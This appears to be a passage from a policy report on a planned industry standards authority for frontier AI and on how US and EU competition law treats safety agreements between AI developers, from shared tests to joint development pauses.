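Meta's absence is partly its own choice. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says that Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea. Nvidia's Huang has said that predictions of AI destroying humanity are irresponsible and have no scientific basis. If he is right, an authority built around catastrophic risks would burden developers for little benefit. But incident reports and audits would be useful even if the worst predictions were wrong, so his objection applies less to them. Nvidia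 also sells chips to AI developers, so it could lose sales if the authority slowed their work.

Both men's companies signed the September accord, and Zuckerberg described its internal risk reviews and outside audits to reporters. Since the accord lets each company set its own standards, Meta may object less to checks than to rules written by its competitors. Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but cautions that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

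No Chinese developer is among the founders either. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American systems. Hassabis would apply the compulsory test to every frontier model released in the United States, wherever it was made, but a private authority could only invite Moonshot to take part. Kahn points out that even a compulsory American test would not cover a model that another government built for its own military.

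### Six pieces of design advice

In July, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, set out six design choices for a body like the one Hassabis proposed. Vinh Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi chief AI adviser at NIST. All three thought the FINRA model reasonable, but argued that details such as funding and access would decide whether people could trust the result. They were writing about a body with government oversight, so their advice is a demanding test for a body without it.

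Their main recommendation is to separate three jobs. Funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, and independent institutions would carry out the evaluations. This is meant to avoid a conflict of interest like the one in credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds.

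The planned authority would be founded by three of the companies it assesses, and it would do at least part of the first job and perhaps the third. On this advice, it should give up one of those jobs or find other funding. Nguyen and colleagues don't name a neutral source of funding, and Hassabis is right that frontier testing is expensive. American car insurers suggest a partial solution because they pay for crash tests and lose money when cars are dangerous. Companies that insure AI products could play a similar role, though they are still much smaller than the developers.

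The second recommendation is to tie developers' funding to model access in multi-year agreements that also cover models they use only internally. Without such agreements, if three companies each paid a third of the authority's budget, one that disliked a finding could leave and withdraw a third of the money and all access to its models. Nobody has reported that the current plan includes such a commitment.

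An authority with early access to every leading model would also be a very attractive target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues want it to decide which findings it will publish, which it will share only with the developer and which the government will classify, before it discovers anything dangerous. They want a small group with security clearance to help improve the tests without writing them. A body without government oversight could adopt both measures, but it would need the government's cooperation from the start.

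Their fourth concern is staff. They want evaluation to become a profession with its own career paths and conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluators don't treat it as a stepping stone to a job at a developer. Such rules will be hard to write, judging by the names reportedly under discussion. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both know the subject well, partly through roles that the authority would have to consider as possible conflicts of interest. Some people on the list had not yet been approached, and the working group may have dropped others.

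The reported plan does better on measurement. Nguyen and colleagues advise certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one day. They also advise admitting that early results are provisional. Rules for incident reports and audits fit this advice well, but a simple pass before release would not, because the developer might change the model a week later.

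They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect funding for work in areas such as privacy. British officials have shown some interest in industry-led standards. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to make that practice mandatory. Offering technical help does not give Britain a vote on the authority's rules.

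Nguyen and colleagues wanted a small coalition to draft the design with the developers and the government. The coalition would include a defence research institution, a civil-society group, measurement scientists and a neutral organiser. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly done the drafting through their own working group. They could still publish the charter before the authority opens and invite objections while the text is easy to change.

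## What competition law lets rivals agree on

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell competing products, so their plan to write safety rules together falls under competition law (antitrust law in the US), and a good purpose doesn't exempt them. They could probably agree, with little legal risk, on how to test a model's medical advice, but an agreement on when to release the model might break the same law that forbids price-fixing.

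### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. There must also be an agreement. If Developer A decides on its own to delay a model by a month, and Developer B sees this and independently does the same, neither has broken section 1. If they promise each other to delay, they have made an agreement, even if nobody writes it down.

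Some agreements between competitors are illegal *per se*, which means that a plaintiff has to prove only that the companies made the agreement, and the companies can't defend it by showing that it had benefits. Courts normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output this way. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how safety cooperation could turn into each of these. Developers might set a minimum price for their safest models, so that nobody could undercut the others by spending less on testing. They might avoid duplicating work by agreeing that one will serve only businesses and another only consumers. Or they might agree to hold back new models until safety research catches up.

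Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. They ask whether the agreement harms competition, whether it also benefits competition, and whether the companies could have achieved those benefits with fewer restrictions. A common medication test would probably pass. It might discourage developers from inventing their own tests, but it would help competition by letting the hospital compare products. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, expects most joint testing and sharing of incident reports to pass this review.

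Courts may refuse to count safety itself as a benefit of an agreement between competitors. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an association of engineers defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers would therefore do better to argue that a common test helps buyers choose than to argue that competition makes AI dangerous. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, which fall mostly on people who never bought the product, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court.

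Competing AI developers have reason to be cautious. The Department of Justice can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can also sue, as can private plaintiffs, who can recover three times their losses.

### Partial protection for joint research and standards bodies

Congress has reduced these risks for some kinds of cooperation. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research projects and standards bodies instead of condemning them outright. For those that notify the government in time, damages are also limited to the plaintiff's actual loss instead of triple that amount. If a flawed joint test cost another developer $10 million in sales, the companies behind it would owe at most $10 million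 instead of $30 million. They may also recover their legal costs if they win.

The act covers joint experiments, testing and exchanges of research information, so Developers A and B could write and try out a medication test under its protection. It doesn't cover exchanges of prices or sales figures that the project doesn't reasonably need. It also excludes agreements that restrict how participants market or supply their products, so a promise to delay a model would get no protection, even if it appeared in the same contract as the test.

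Standards bodies have been eligible for this protection since 2004 if they have open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. It covers the body but not the companies that take part. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might not qualify if its three founders made all the decisions, so the founders have a legal reason to admit hospitals and open-weight developers. The founders could separately notify the government of their joint research, but that would protect only the research.

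### Boiler controls, plastic pipes and smog

Standards bodies need such procedures because companies have used standards bodies against competitors. In one of the leading cases, Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel after a short delay when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the American boiler code for ASME, the engineers' society that publishes it. In 1971 he and a colleague met the subcommittee's chairman to plan a question to ASME about devices with a delay. The chairman drafted the reply, which implied that such devices were unsafe, and ASME sent it out on its letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

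In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable after volunteers on one of its committees used their positions to cast a competitor's product as unsafe. ASME was liable because the volunteers appeared to speak for it, even though it had not approved their scheme and gained nothing from it. An AI standards body could face a similar claim over its ground truth. Suppose an employee of Developer A sat on the committee that rules on disputed labels, and persuaded it to label Developer B's usual answer to a question about warfarin unsafe. If A's sales staff then showed the ruling to hospitals, B could sue both A and the standards body.

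Letting everyone vote doesn't solve the problem. In 1980 the members of the National Fire Protection Association were due to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic as well as steel conduit, the pipe that protects wires inside buildings. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change. It lost by 394 votes to 390, and a maker of plastic conduit sued.

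Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, replied that it had only been lobbying, since many governments adopt the code as law. Antitrust law generally lets companies ask governments for rules that hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) because the association was private and many of its members had a financial interest in the result. The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules. An AI benchmark group that anyone can join would therefore be wise to limit how many votes one developer can control.

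Competitors can also cooperate to delay safety improvements. In the 1950s, American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls royalty-free, which looked like a public service. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had promised not to compete in developing or installing the equipment. According to the government, they had agreed to keep exhaust controls off cars in California until the 1967 models, and installed them a year earlier only after the state approved devices from independent suppliers.

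The companies denied this and settled the case that October, before trial. In a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, they agreed not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls or exchange confidential information about it. The decree also restricted joint statements to regulators about emission standards. No court decided whether the allegations were true, so the case is a weak legal precedent. But the same kind of agreement is a real danger for AI. If developers promised to adopt new safeguards only when all of them were ready, the slowest developer would delay the others.

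### Five agreements, from a shared test to a slowdown

No court appears to have ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers. These estimates of risk under American law rest on the general rules and the older cases:

| Agreement | Legal risk | Facts that lower it | Facts that raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common test method | Low | Anyone can help write it, use it or ignore it | Members promise not to use or advertise other tests |
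| Shared set of labelled answers | Low | People without a stake in the result decide disputes | Members also agree on what to pay annotators |
| Exchange of incident data | Low to moderate | A third party collects the data and publishes only rates | Members see each other's sales, customers or release plans |
| Minimum score before release | Moderate to high | Independent experts recommend a score, and each developer decides whether to follow it | Members promise to withhold models that score lower, or shut out developers that fail |
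| Joint limit on the pace of development | High | A law requires it | Competitors promise each other to hold back |

**A common test method** mostly gives buyers information. The legal risk rises if developers also agree to stop competing on safety beyond the test. Suppose Developer B has its own, harder medication test, and its model does unusually well on it. If the developers had agreed to advertise only the common score, a hospital choosing a model would never hear about B's result, and B would have less reason to improve on it.

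**A shared set of labelled answers** carries similar risks, plus the risk of fixing wages. Companies compete for workers as well as customers, so an agreement between them on wages is a form of price-fixing. Five developers can jointly hire pharmacists at $100 an hour to label responses for a shared project, but they can't agree to pay pharmacists no more than $100 an hour for each company's own work.

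When rivals exchange incident data, making it comparable can require them to share commercially sensitive information. An incident count means little without the number of conversations and a breakdown by type of use, but a competitor could also use those figures to see how fast a product is growing and who uses it. Felstead warns that release dates and pricing plans are especially sensitive, and that access to an unreleased model might let a competitor infer them.

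Adding companies' figures together hides each company's own figure only if enough companies contribute. If just A and B report a combined 5 billion conversations, A can subtract its own 3 billion and learn that B had 2 billion. American agencies once told health-care companies that they could safely exchange price and cost surveys if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed to each figure, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew this advice in 2023, and the few frontier developers would have struggled to meet its conditions anyway. A neutral body could instead calculate each company's incident rate and publish it without the number of conversations.

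**A minimum score before release** goes further, because it can keep products off the market. If an independent body recommended a score of 90, the hospital could refuse models below it, and each developer could decide for itself how to respond. If the developers promised each other not to release any model that scored below 90, a court might see that as an agreement to limit output. They could reply that they had only set a quality standard. That defence would be stronger if the experts had chosen 90 because of evidence about harm to patients, and weaker if the founders' models scored 91 and a cheaper competitor's scored 89.

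The risk is greater still if companies act together against a developer that fails a common test. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit by the maker of a gas burner that lacked an industry association's seal of approval. Gas companies had allegedly refused to supply anyone who used it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent computers to other AI developers, so they would run a similar risk if they agreed not to host any model that failed the test.

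**A joint limit on the pace of development** looks most like the output restrictions that courts condemn without hearing a justification. Felstead applies the law to a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models until the danger was under control. The risk depends on what makes them pause:

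- If each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If the developers sign a contract with each other, they run a considerable risk of *per se* condemnation.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and the auditor tells all of them when to pause, they have a better defence. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
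- If a law requires the pause, obeying it is not a conspiracy.

Courts sometimes decline to apply the *per se* rule to a kind of agreement they have little experience with, or in an industry, such as a sports league, that needs some common rules to have a product at all. An AI developer could try the first argument, but the second would be difficult because developers have been selling models without a joint limit for years.

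Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but they are also evidence of an agreement, which makes the pause easier to challenge in court. Vague public statements of support carry less legal risk, but they give no developer a good reason to expect the others to stop.

In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious competitor comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but assisting would presumably need the competitor's consent, and the charter leaves the details to individual agreements. Felstead thinks such an agreement could count as an illegal limit on output, though the charter is too vague to tell when the promise would apply.

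### European rules

European Union law reaches similar results through Article 101 of the EU treaty, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition by their purpose or effect. It exempts agreements that bring benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, impose only the restrictions needed to achieve them, and leave real competition in place. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and everyone can obtain it on fair terms.

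In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had broken competition law through their technical cooperation. They had met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue. The Commission did not object to their agreeing on the shape of the filler neck, but they had also agreed on tank sizes and on not competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. AI developers in Europe could therefore agree on a minimum safety score with less risk if they made clear that each remained free to exceed it and to advertise that it had.

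### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between AI companies, or at least enabled them. He said the government did not have to take part, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws before starting work. The next day, Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

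Both could be right, because they might have been thinking of different conversations. Under most readings of competition law, rivals can work on a common test without a waiver. Amodei also proposed limiting the rate of progress, which carries a much higher legal risk.

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this gives subscribers less for their money, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They seek triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement, but say they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

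The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, quotes its claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' favourable replies as the acceptance. They also treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. This argument could make other companies more reluctant to ask for permission, even though a cautious company ought to ask.

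The plaintiffs have a difficult case. An executive who praises a competitor's proposal hasn't necessarily promised to carry it out, and companies may respond to the same danger in the same way without agreeing to. OpenAI confirmed that it was working with its rivals on safety standards, which is different from agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them, perhaps by delaying an improvement they would otherwise have received. But the companies can't defend themselves just by showing that they meant well, since the complaint doesn't accuse them of inventing their safety concerns. The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these questions by early December.

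American officials were skeptical of a waiver. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. "Moat-digging" is business slang for protecting an established company from new competitors. The charge is plausible, because a company that is ahead loses less from a general slowdown than one trying to catch up. It is less persuasive against an exemption that covers only warnings about dangerous abilities, since sharing those would help smaller developers too.

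Another American official was more open to possible safety collaborations and wanted to hear more about them before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. As the title indicates, the European enforcer at the same event saw competition as a protection against AI's risks.

### The case for an exemption

Supporters of an exemption point out that only a statute can give developers certainty. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but it can't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. Even a company that expects to win may want to avoid years of litigation. If its lawyers therefore advise it not to tell a competitor about a dangerous flaw, the public bears the risk.

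Congress has written a narrow antitrust exemption before, in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which let companies exchange information about cyber threats and help each other deal with them. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for frontier models. It would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from such a model. Under the institute's proposal, companies would be safe from damages, but the government could ask a court to stop conduct that turns out to be anticompetitive.

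An exemption of this kind would cover sharing the discovery that disguising a request in a certain way gets models to explain how to grow a virus, but it would not clearly cover a joint pause. Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow pauses with a specific safety trigger, a time limit and a transparent process that others can review. Such an amendment would be harder to write, because its drafters would have to define the trigger before anyone had seen the danger.

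Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may already give the president another option. It provides for voluntary agreements between companies to help national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Officials would have to supervise an AI agreement under this law, so it would not suit an authority that intends to work without government oversight.

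### The case for agency guidance

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that Congress would write rules that new technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies can easily change or withdraw their guidance.

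In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. They opened a public inquiry into what should replace them in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way in July. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, told the inquiry that cooperation on AI can strengthen competition. It wants the agencies to ask whether an arrangement is likely to harm consumers, for example by limiting output or suppressing innovation, instead of whether competitors are coordinating at all.

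The old guidelines included "safety zones" for cooperation that the agencies presumed lawful. One covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Another covered companies with no more than 20 per cent of a market between them. The leading AI developers would probably fail both tests if they all cooperated, so new guidance would need to look at what they share instead of how large they are. In a March Lawfare article, Felstead asked the agencies to state that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

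Guidance doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs, and a new administration can abandon it. One of the Chamber's experts argued that the Supreme Court's decision about the engineers leaves the agencies no authority to weigh safety against harm to competition. If that is right, the agencies could use guidance to explain why common tests are lawful, but not to make an agreed slowdown lawful.

### The case for leaving the law alone

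Opponents of changing the law can point to joint work that developers have already done without needing a new exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement the same year, and employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia helped to write a common benchmark. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. However, the projects that went ahead don't show how many others the companies' lawyers stopped.

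Some critics distrust the companies' motives as well. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Even Felstead, who wants clearer protection for safety work, thinks enforcers are right to be suspicious of agreements between the leading companies in such a concentrated industry. An expert on the Chamber's panel preferred direct regulation of AI to any antitrust exemption, arguing that the major developers have shown they lack the incentive to protect the public.

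Regulation has a clear legal advantage over a private agreement as a way to limit the pace of development. If Congress required every developer to stop at the same threshold, none would need a promise from its competitors, and the limit would bind even companies that refused to sign a private agreement. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation and describes steps Anthropic is taking on its own. But Congress may not act soon, and a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one.

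Developers don't have to wait for Congress before agreeing on common tests, labels and incident reports. The founders of the planned authority could send its draft charter to the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue over a proposed arrangement. Felstead suggests that companies may have avoided these reviews because the department can decline to answer, which would leave them more worried than before. A favourable letter also would not prevent a private lawsuit. But the department normally publishes the request and its reply, so smaller developers and hospitals could see what the founders had asked permission to do.
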